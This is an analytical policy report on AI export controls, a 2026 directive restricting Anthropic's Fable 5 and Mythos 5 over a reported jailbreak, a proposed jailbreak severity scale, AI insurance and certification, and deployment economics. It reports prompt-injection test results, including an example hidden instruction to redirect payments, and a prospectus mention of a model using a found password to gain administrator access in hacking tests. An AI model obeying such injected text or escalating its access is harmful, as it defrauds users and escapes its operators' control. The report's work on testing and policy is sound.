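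On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The press release did not repeal the rule, whose text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to rule on the announcement's legal status.

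The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether the rule's control on model weights would have worked.

The November rule still controls chips and computing access. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that meet reporting conditions.

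### Six tests for a trigger

A law can base a control on compute or on capability, and each has weaknesses:

| | Compute trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Yes, because developers set a compute budget at the outset | No, only a forecast |
| Verifiable | From training records and chip use, if the developer shares them | By repeating the tests, if the developer gives access |
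| Hard to game | No: a developer can stop just below the threshold or train on another model's outputs | No: a developer can test half-heartedly, or train the model to fail |
| Robust to efficiency gains | No | Yes |
| Close to the harm | Only loosely | Closer, if the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Legally certain | Yes, because it is a number | Only if the government fixes the tasks, tools, budget and pass mark |

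For chips, the first row nearly settles the choice, because the official has to decide before the buyer has trained anything. That makes the volume of computing power a reasonable measure for the November rule. But a developer can't export weights until it has finished training, and by then somebody can test the model, so compute loses its main advantage. Its remaining advantages are that operations are easy to count and the count gives a clear legal line.

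Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold less effective every year. If the operations needed for a given ability halve annually, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and the threshold would miss it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, point to new model designs that need less computation and to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. They also worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release worse models. That seems unlikely at the leading companies, which compete on ability, but a smaller company might do it.

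Careful drafting can close some of these gaps. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer that used more than a tenth of its training operations on unpublished data from another model had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations on the outputs of a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have counted as at least 1.7 × 10^26. The requirement would have been much harder to enforce against a foreign company that had copied an American model without permission.

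Lawmakers can also tie a compute threshold more closely to the harm by varying it with the subject of a model's training data. The US Treasury restricts investment in Chinese AI companies, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that its threshold for prohibited deals is 10^25 operations in general but 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

They still want some bright line, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. A capability trigger can also be a bright line if officials publish the method, the pass mark and a few sample tasks, and keep the other tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

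### Selecting by compute and deciding by tests

A government can use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then base the licence decision on the results. This saves money, but either stage can miss dangerous models. Suppose developers train 500 models in a year and 20 are dangerous. If the threshold selects 50 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones, and the tests detect 80% of those, the government finds about 13 of the 20. A lower threshold might select 150 models, including 19 dangerous ones, and the tests would detect about 15 of those 19.

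The lower threshold requires three times as many tests to find two more dangerous models, which may well be worth it. A threshold that only leads to a test should be lower than one that leads straight to a ban, because a test can clear a harmless model above the threshold, while a dangerous model below it goes untested. Officials should also be able to select a model below the threshold when they have other evidence about it, as the European Commission can.

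The tests should then measure the gap between the closed model and what the recipient can already get. In its 2024 recommendations on open models, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly advised the government to track the capability gap between open and closed models, along with other indicators of risk, and compare these indicators with thresholds set in advance.

Such gaps are harder to measure than single scores. If a closed model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the best free model solves 45, the gap is 15 percentage points. But assuming the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. If the law required a licence only for a gap of more than 10 points, this result couldn't show whether one was needed. The testers would need several hundred tasks, and would have to put equal effort into getting the best performance from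 each model. They would also have to repeat the comparison whenever someone released a better free model.

The government doesn't seem well placed to do this yet. CAISI has tested some Chinese open-weight models, but the White House's voluntary testing framework apparently leaves open-weight models out, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that officials were considering adding them.

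Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls a control based on such a gap an "incremental-risk" approach. The alternative is to control a model because it has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. That could cover nearly every advanced model, but Hoefer takes seriously its defenders' argument that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers something new may mean acting too late. Hoefer also suspects that agencies will drift towards this approach because it is easier to administer, since it requires much less knowledge of what other models can do.

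The argument about acting too late is strongest for model weights, because a developer can't take them back once they have been exported. A developer that sells only access can end it later, though it can't undo an attack that a customer has already carried out.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models without choosing publicly between these approaches. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates:

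- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners.
- **12 June:** Commerce required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.
- **26 June:** Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

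A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the restrictions. In a PBS NewsHour segment, Sy and Hudgins reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday, 12 June. The president agreed that it was a concern, and the restrictions followed abruptly.

Officials had some reason to worry about a reported weakness in the new safeguards, because Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview that spring for lack of good enough ones. Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

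Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given the researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. The report described software flaws that Fable 5 had identified and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

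Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself, and it had an interest in getting its product back on sale. But Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter whom Sy interviewed, said that many of the security experts who saw the Amazon report also thought that other models could do similar things and that the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

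The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report provided little capability that wasn't already available. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, since someone who kept working on it might have got more out of the model. It also doesn't show that Mythos 5 itself had close substitutes. Anthropic says the model is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an official could have made a reasonable case for controlling its weights, though the Amazon report added almost nothing to that case.

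Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how the filter would handle others. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". By then officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of this. If this account is accurate, the Commerce Department's decision to restrict the model is odd, because its own testing unit thought well of the original safeguards. But CAISI may have reached that view after the order, since Anthropic doesn't give a date.

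Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that Washington has done lasting damage by teaching foreign customers to see reliance on American AI as a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it for its borderless access. A Japanese laboratory advertised a model as carrying no risk of export controls.

That seems right about the marketing, although Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in a day. CAISI estimated that the model's hacking ability was months behind, so it was no replacement for Mythos 5. For most customers, who want help with ordinary work, a free model that nobody could switch off may have been good enough.

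Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, but the order still barred some of Anthropic's engineers from accessing the company's own models.

### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

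American law counts sending a controlled item abroad as an export, and counts the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export." Whether using an AI model to answer a user's question amounts to either is disputed, because the user never receives the model's weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the argument Commerce would probably make, which is that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access can eventually transfer much of the original model's ability. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

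The essay disputes the argument. BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not, by itself, a release. Its deemed export rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, and the act would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

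The stated grounds also did not match the order well. One power Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether it had.

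The Diffusion Rule wouldn't have helped Commerce much, because its control on model weights did not cover access over the internet. The control was still in the regulations in June, but BIS wasn't enforcing it.

Anyone who designs tests for export officials needs to know whether only model weights count as an export or whether access to the model does too. If only weights count, the official needs to know what a model can do with its safeguards removed, and whether someone can bypass the public version's filters is irrelevant. If access counts too, the official also needs to know how well the safeguards hold.

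### A scale for jailbreak severity

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic argues that the dispute grew partly because the industry has no agreed way to say how serious one is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
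| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of tasks | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known |

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain and breadth. Anthropic doesn't score the finding on the other two criteria in its announcement.

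Capability gain is close to what an export official already has to consider, so the scale could be useful outside the companies. But Anthropic hasn't said how to combine the scores, and adding them would give bad results. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5. A well-known trick that works immediately but offers nothing new might score 1, 1, 5 and 5, for a total of 12. The harmless trick would then get priority over a difficult, little-known technique that gives experts a powerful new ability, which might score 5, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 11. It would be better to look at capability gain first and use the other criteria to decide how quickly to respond.

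A jailbreak's discoverability can also change overnight if somebody posts the technique online, so developers would have to rescore each jailbreak as circumstances changed. Developers also have a reason to give jailbreaks of their own models low scores. Government testers could score the same jailbreak separately, without seeing the developer's score.

The proposal covers what developers should do, such as deploying emergency protections against the worst jailbreaks as soon as they confirm their severity. It doesn't yet cover when a government should restrict a model.

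### Acting on one finding without a threshold

Officials may have been right to act quickly. Suppose society loses 5 units a day if they withdraw Fable 5 and 100 a day if they leave a serious bypass open, and they think there is a 10% chance that the reported bypass is serious. Leaving the model available has an expected loss of 10 units a day, which is more than 5, so they should withdraw it. If two days of testing then show that weaker models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 2%, the expected loss falls to 2 units a day and they should restore it.

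Two days without the model and 16 with it would have an expected loss of 2 × 5 + 16 × 2 = 42. Keeping the model off for all 18 days would have an expected loss of 90. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the length of the withdrawal was harder to justify than its speed. Comparing a limited set of outputs with those of weaker models probably takes days rather than weeks.

A narrower order might have disrupted even less work. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send all security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 until testers had checked the report. Fable 5's filters already sent some requests there. Everyone else could have kept working. Restricting users by nationality did little to address a fault in the filters, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

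Hoefer points out that the government had published no standard linking test results to restrictions. Anthropic therefore couldn't know beforehand what would get its model withdrawn, or afterwards exactly what evidence would get it reinstated. Other developers couldn't tell whether a similar report about their own models would lead to the same order. The secrecy also encouraged speculation that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

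Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds for all developers. When someone reports a way to bypass a model's safeguards, a workable rule might allow an immediate restriction of up to three days while government testers try to reproduce it. They would extend the restriction only if the bypass worked and gave users a dangerous ability they couldn't get from the best freely available model. The restriction would end once the testers failed to bypass the repaired safeguards in a fixed number of attempts. The White House's unpublished framework may contain something like this.

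## What insurers need from capability and safety tests

An insurer can't stop a company from using an AI model, but it can refuse to pay for what goes wrong, and some companies will treat that as a ban. The underwriter, who decides what the insurer covers and on what terms, has four main choices:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cover AI at the ordinary price | AI adds little to the client's existing risks | Claims from similar firms with and without AI |
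| Charge more | AI adds losses that the insurer can estimate | How often the client's own system fails, and what each failure costs |
| Cap the payout | Ordinary losses are predictable but the worst ones aren't | The most that one failure could cost, and how many clients it would affect |
| Exclude AI | The insurer can't estimate the losses, or can't afford them | Anything that would make one of the other choices possible |

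### From a test score to a premium

At its simplest, an insurer sets a premium like this:

Premium = claim frequency × claim severity + expenses + a charge for uncertainty

Frequency is the number of claims expected from a client in a year, and severity is their average size. A client with a 2% yearly chance of a $250,000 claim has an expected loss of $5,000.

Suppose that client is a retailer whose AI agent answers 100,000 customer questions a year, and the model behind it scored 99% on a customer service benchmark. If the agent does as well for the retailer, it will make 1,000 mistakes a year. If one mistake in 1,000 does serious harm, and one harmed customer in 50 makes a claim, the insurer should expect 100,000 × 1% × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 0.02 claims a year. Of those four numbers, the benchmark supplies only the 1% error rate, and only if the retailer's customers ask questions like those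 in the test. The retailer's own trials would be better evidence. If one mistake in 500 did serious harm, the insurer should expect twice as many claims, even though the benchmark score would be the same.

The score is even less useful for predicting severity, which depends on what the retailer lets the agent do. An agent that only explains the returns policy might cost the retailer a few refunds, while one that can make payments might empty its account. A better model could lead to bigger claims, because the retailer would trust it with more.

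Hacking scores also matter to insurers because cyber policies cover clients' losses from attacks. If models become much better at hacking, last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

Insurers normally estimate the frequency and severity of losses from past claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a CSIS paper, illustrates how little the record on AI helps them. Its examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and include the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used a deepfake.

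Allen attributes all of these to one kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content. This makes the range look worse than it is, because Arup was the victim of a fraud and Anthropic's case concerned copyright. An insurer that priced chatbot mistakes, fraud and copyright separately would face a narrower range for each, but it would have fewer past claims to work from.

### When every client uses the same model

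The charge for uncertainty depends largely on how many clients could claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $250,000 claim. It expects 20 claims a year, costing $5 million. If the firms' failures are independent, then in 99 years out of 100 it will have no more than about 31 claims, so a bad year costs about $7.75 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms use one model with a 2% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once. The expected yearly loss is still $5 million (2% × $250 million), but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $250 million about once in 50 years.

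The insurer has to have money ready for the bad year, and the investors who supply that money want a return. If they want 8% a year on everything above the expected loss, the reserve adds this much to each premium:

| Models in use | Expected yearly loss | Loss in a 1-in-100 bad year | Yearly cost of the reserve per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | $5 million | $7.75 million | $220 |
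| Five models, 200 firms on each | $5 million | $50 million | $3,600 |
| One model for everyone | $5 million | $250 million | $19,600 |

In the last case, the reserve costs nearly four times as much as the expected claims. The insurer could cap each payout at $50,000, which would reduce its total payouts in the bad year to $50 million, but the clients would bear the other $200 million.

An underwriter therefore needs to know which model each client runs and whether different models fail on the same tasks, which average scores can't show. Two models that each fail 2% of tasks will both fail on only 0.04% of them if their failures are independent, but on the full 2% if they fail on the same ones. Testers who run several models on one set of tasks already have the data to calculate this overlap, and could publish it with little extra work.

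### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. General liability insurance, which pays when a firm injures someone or damages their property, would often have covered an AI accident because nothing in the wording excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

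| Form | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", a phrase that could cover a great deal. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that lets a run of defective products through a factory's checks. A court might have to decide whether marking a product as acceptable counts as a response.

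The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so, as Allen points out, a claimant's allegation that AI was involved is enough for it to apply. Test results are worthless to a client with this exclusion, because it applies equally to firms with excellent records and careless ones.

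An exclusion affects a client only once the insurer adds it to that client's policy, usually at renewal. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but Phillips (2026) says in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that not all have put them into effect. Allen reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to remove AI from existing policies. AIG, one of the insurers that filed, told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

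Some predictions go further than this evidence supports. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a co-founder of Testudo, an AI insurance firm, who expected 95% of insurers to use the forms immediately. Testudo has a commercial interest in that forecast because it sells cover to firms that lose theirs. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the same article, which Carrier Management republished, expected rapid adoption but could see why some insurers might hold back. Their clients could go elsewhere, and some insurers would rather charge extra for the risk.

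Allen argues that insurance has already become the most important regulator of AI use in America. The claim seems premature because nobody appears to have published a count of the policies with an exclusion. It may become true if the next renewals go the way Allen expects.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will offer American businesses a stand-alone policy for AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data, or giving inaccurate or unsafe answers. The cover can include money lost through manipulated payments, charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop, and claims from people the agent harmed.

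Several of these incidents involve an agent doing something its owner didn't ask for, so they depend more on propensity than capability. Others happen because an outsider manipulated the agent. An underwriter for this kind of policy would learn more from tests of obedience and resistance to hijacking than from almost any measure of capability.

Insurers differ in how much testing they want. Testudo planned its policy without what Independent Agent calls "invasive, time-consuming audits". Allen reports that Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a client manages its AI. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures.

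Munich Re's approach comes closest to using a test score as an insurance figure. If a policy paid out whenever a mortgage tool's error rate rose above 2%, running the tool on several thousand past applications would measure almost exactly what the insurer was covering. Testers can't do the same for a general-purpose agent because its owner may give it a new job next month.

These policies are also small. Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, when some AI lawsuits involve billions.

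### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, is trying to connect testing with insurance. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company plans to have independent auditors try to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and to price insurance according to how safe the system is. Its co-founder, Rune Kvist, compared this pricing to the better rates that drivers get for having airbags.

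Suppose half of an insurer's applicants have a 1% yearly chance of a $250,000 claim and half have a 3% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least the average expected loss of $5,000. The safer firms, whose expected loss is only $2,500, may not buy, which leaves the insurer with clients whose expected loss is $7,500 each. Economists call this adverse selection. A test that separated the two groups would let the insurer offer both a fair price.

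ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company to get an insurance policy for them backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the company says the certification made the cover possible. So test results can affect whether an insurer offers cover. Its announcement doesn't give the premium, the coverage limit or the pass rate, so it doesn't show whether better results would have lowered the premium.

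An insurer could still face many claims from a system that passed every test. With no failures in 5,835 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.05%, or up to 500 failures in a million similar conversations. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and the upper bound for each category would be about 0.7%. But the tests are deliberately hostile, so ordinary calls may go wrong less often.

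Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, is concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate picks its own auditor and decides which agent to submit, since AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent". Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated.

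AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims from badly tested agents. That is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself pays. Kvist has said that "leading insurers" offer cover to firms with the certificate, which suggests that other companies bear at least some of the losses.

Zeltser still considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to AI agents. An underwriter should check which agent, tools and model version the tests covered. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the underwriter should also ask for the results of AIUC's latest quarterly retest.

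### Whether test results predict claims

There seems to be no public evidence that AI systems with better test results lead to fewer or smaller insurance claims, and no insurer or certifier appears to have published figures showing this. AIUC sensibly models its tests on documented failures, but a realistic test can still be a poor predictor of claims.

An insurer would need many clients to find out whether certified firms make fewer claims. Suppose 3% of uncertified firms make a claim each year and 1% of certified ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year, the insurer would need almost 800 firms in each group. If certification only reduced the rate from 2% to 1.5%, it would need nearly 11,000 in each. Certified firms may also have been more careful already, so the insurer would have to compare firms of similar size and habits. By the time it had an answer,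 most of the firms would probably be using newer models.

Insurers could shorten the wait by recording near misses as well as claims, and by pooling their records. Each record should include the model version, the agent's permissions and any test results the underwriter saw. Without those results, nobody will be able to check the tests against the claims later.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that the evidence won't appear without a deliberate effort. FDD (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, says policymakers had hoped cyber insurance would show which security measures work, but that few measures still have good empirical backing. Insurers rely heavily on what clients say about themselves, and clients may exaggerate. FDD adds that insurers haven't used the claims process to hold clients to their promises.

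### Cover for the developers

A retailer's losses from a faulty chatbot are mostly limited, and insurers will in time be able to count them. A developer whose model helps someone build a weapon poses a very different problem, because the worst losses have no precedent and could exceed any insurer's funds. Testudo won't yet cover AI developers, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, according to Allen.

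In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm that AI could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company also said that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the money or the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

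Smaller losses have already exceeded Anthropic's cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance didn't pay for all of the $1.5 billion settlement, and that the company has given some uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). Allen describes the opposite, where AI suppliers cap their liability and leave customers with the rest. Because the contract determines who bears the loss, an underwriter has to read it as well as the test report.

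Insurers can't use past claims to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, so capability tests matter more to them than to the retailer. An underwriter would want to know whether the model gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, how well its safeguards hold, and what went wrong during earlier tests. The auditors that six developers must hire under the White House accord could confirm some of this, but the underwriter would still have to guess how likely an attack is and what it would cost.

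Investors use the same disclosures to make different decisions. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the prospectus. They include break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests, including one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. An insurer would ask how often this happens and who would have to pay, while a shareholder is more likely to ask how it could affect sales. Anthropic also warned that its evaluations might lead it to delay, restrict or cancel a release, which could hurt its competitive position, so even a test that works as intended is a financial risk to investors.

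The prospectus doesn't help much in judging how likely any of this is. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they have good reason to include unlikely ones. Anthropic's shares went on sale less than a month later, and an investor who wanted to use the evaluations would have needed at least a rough idea of how often they had delayed a release and how much revenue each delay had cost.

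### Can insurers make AI safer?

The hopeful view is that insurers act as private regulators because it is profitable. A blog post from LawAI, whose author works for AIUC, argues that insurers want lower risks so that they can win customers with cheaper cover, and that once they have sold a policy they gain from every accident they prevent. It cites the fall in road deaths per mile during the 20th century. American car insurers did fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. But better roads, traffic laws and medicine also saved lives, and the institute could compare its tests with a huge number of real crashes.

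Cyber insurance is the closer comparison, but people disagree about whether it has improved security. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that insurers' requirements raised security standards for everyone. FDD is much more doubtful. Both could be partly right, since firms may have adopted measures to get cover without anybody learning which of them prevented attacks. FDD's doubt matters more to a test designer, because firms could spend a lot of money on the wrong precautions if nobody has checked the requirements against losses.

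An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay for. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm and holds $300 million of cover. A safety measure that halved the chance would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year, but it would save the insurer only $1.5 million, or nothing if the policy excluded AI. The developer's incentive is limited too, because it can't pay more than it owns.

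Allen's proposals for CSIS address some of this. They include:

- a national database of AI incidents, run by NIST
- a working group within the association of state insurance regulators
- licences for independent verifiers, who would check how well companies manage AI risks
- a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, like those for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

The database would probably help insurers most with pricing, provided it also recorded how much AI people were using. Fifty incidents among 1,000 agents is a much higher rate than fifty among a million. The verifiers could reduce adverse selection, but insurers would still need claims data to know whether a verifier's approval was worth a discount.

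The backstop is harder to judge. It might persuade insurers to sell cover they now refuse, but if taxpayers bore the largest losses without charging for it, developers and insurers would have even less reason to prevent them. The nuclear scheme deals with this partly by making all reactor operators contribute after a serious accident at any one reactor. Under a similar rule, AI developers would have a financial reason to demand each other's test results.

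The terrorism scheme includes an exercise that insurers could copy before any disaster. Each year, according to AI Frontiers, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Capability testers could help write a scenario for an AI version, such as one in which a model that has just solved a hardened network range attacks several hundred hospitals in a weekend. Each insurer would then have to find out how many of those hospitals it covers.

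## Helping businesses choose and deploy a model

Before an insurer covers an AI system's mistakes, the client has to decide which model to use and for which task, what the system may do without approval, who checks its work, and under what conditions to switch it off.

How much a business can find out about a model depends on what it buys. A software company that builds an invoice-processing tool on a model such as Claude Fable 5.1 picks the model, writes its instructions and chooses its tools, so it can test each of these. A wholesaler that buys the finished tool can test only the whole product, and may not know which model it uses. If the software company switches to a cheaper model, the wholesaler might not notice until suppliers complain about their payments.

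### What dangerous-capability results leave out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. That finding matters a great deal to a release committee, but it doesn't help a wholesaler judge how well the model handles invoices.

Such results do affect customers indirectly, through the safeguards. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 has filters that pass some harmless requests to the older Opus 4.8. On one security benchmark, Opus 4.8 handled 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. Ordinary office work presumably triggers the filters much less often. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from June 2026, found that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers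 also withheld their private prompts because of Anthropic's new data retention policy, which is also worth reading for a business with confidential invoices.

The wholesaler needs to know how often the tool makes mistakes on the company's own invoices and how it behaves with the company's data and payment system. It also needs notice of changes to the tool and some assurance that access will continue. Because outsiders write the invoices, it needs to know how well the tool resists prompt injection, in which a hidden instruction such as "send future payments to this account" hijacks the tool.

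System cards cover prompt injection, but the success rates they report vary widely with the attacker. On a fixed set of about 1,800 known attacks against Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1% within 15 attempts. With 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, an attacker that had practised on the test scenarios succeeded at least once in 31 of them, or 18 when Anthropic switched on extra protections. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many tries. Still, a software company should ask whether the access it is buying includes the extra protections.

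The most capable model isn't always the most resistant. Without those protections, the same attacker succeeded in only 7 of the 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in its own tests, but a buyer can't compare that with Anthropic's figures because the attacks were different.

Some changes are hard for a customer to spot. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective on requests about building advanced AI models, at first without telling the user. Anthropic revised its description of this safeguard two days after launch, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Few businesses build such models, but a customer whose requests fell under a similar restriction would get worse answers without being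 told why.

### A break-even error rate

Suppose each invoice that the tool handles correctly saves the wholesaler $4, after paying for the tool, and each mistake costs $200. If e is the error rate:

Gain per invoice = $4 × (1 − e) − $200 × e = $4 − $204e

The gain is positive only if e is below 4 ÷ 204, or about 1.96%. Even a tool that is right 98% of the time would lose the wholesaler 8 cents an invoice.

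Human checking changes the sum. Suppose a check costs $1.50 and catches 80% of errors, and a clerk then does those invoices by hand, which saves nothing. The gain is now $2.50 − $44e, so the tool can be wrong up to 5.7% of the time before the wholesaler loses money. If the tool can flag the fifth of invoices that it is least sure of, and these contain three-quarters of the errors, the wholesaler could check only those:

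| Error rate | Gain with no checks | Gain with every invoice checked | Gain with the flagged fifth checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.98 | $2.28 | $3.28 |
| 1% | $1.96 | $2.06 | $2.86 |
| 2% | −$0.08 | $1.62 | $2.02 |
| 5% | −$6.20 | $0.30 | −$0.50 |
| Break-even | 2.0% | 5.7% | 4.4% |

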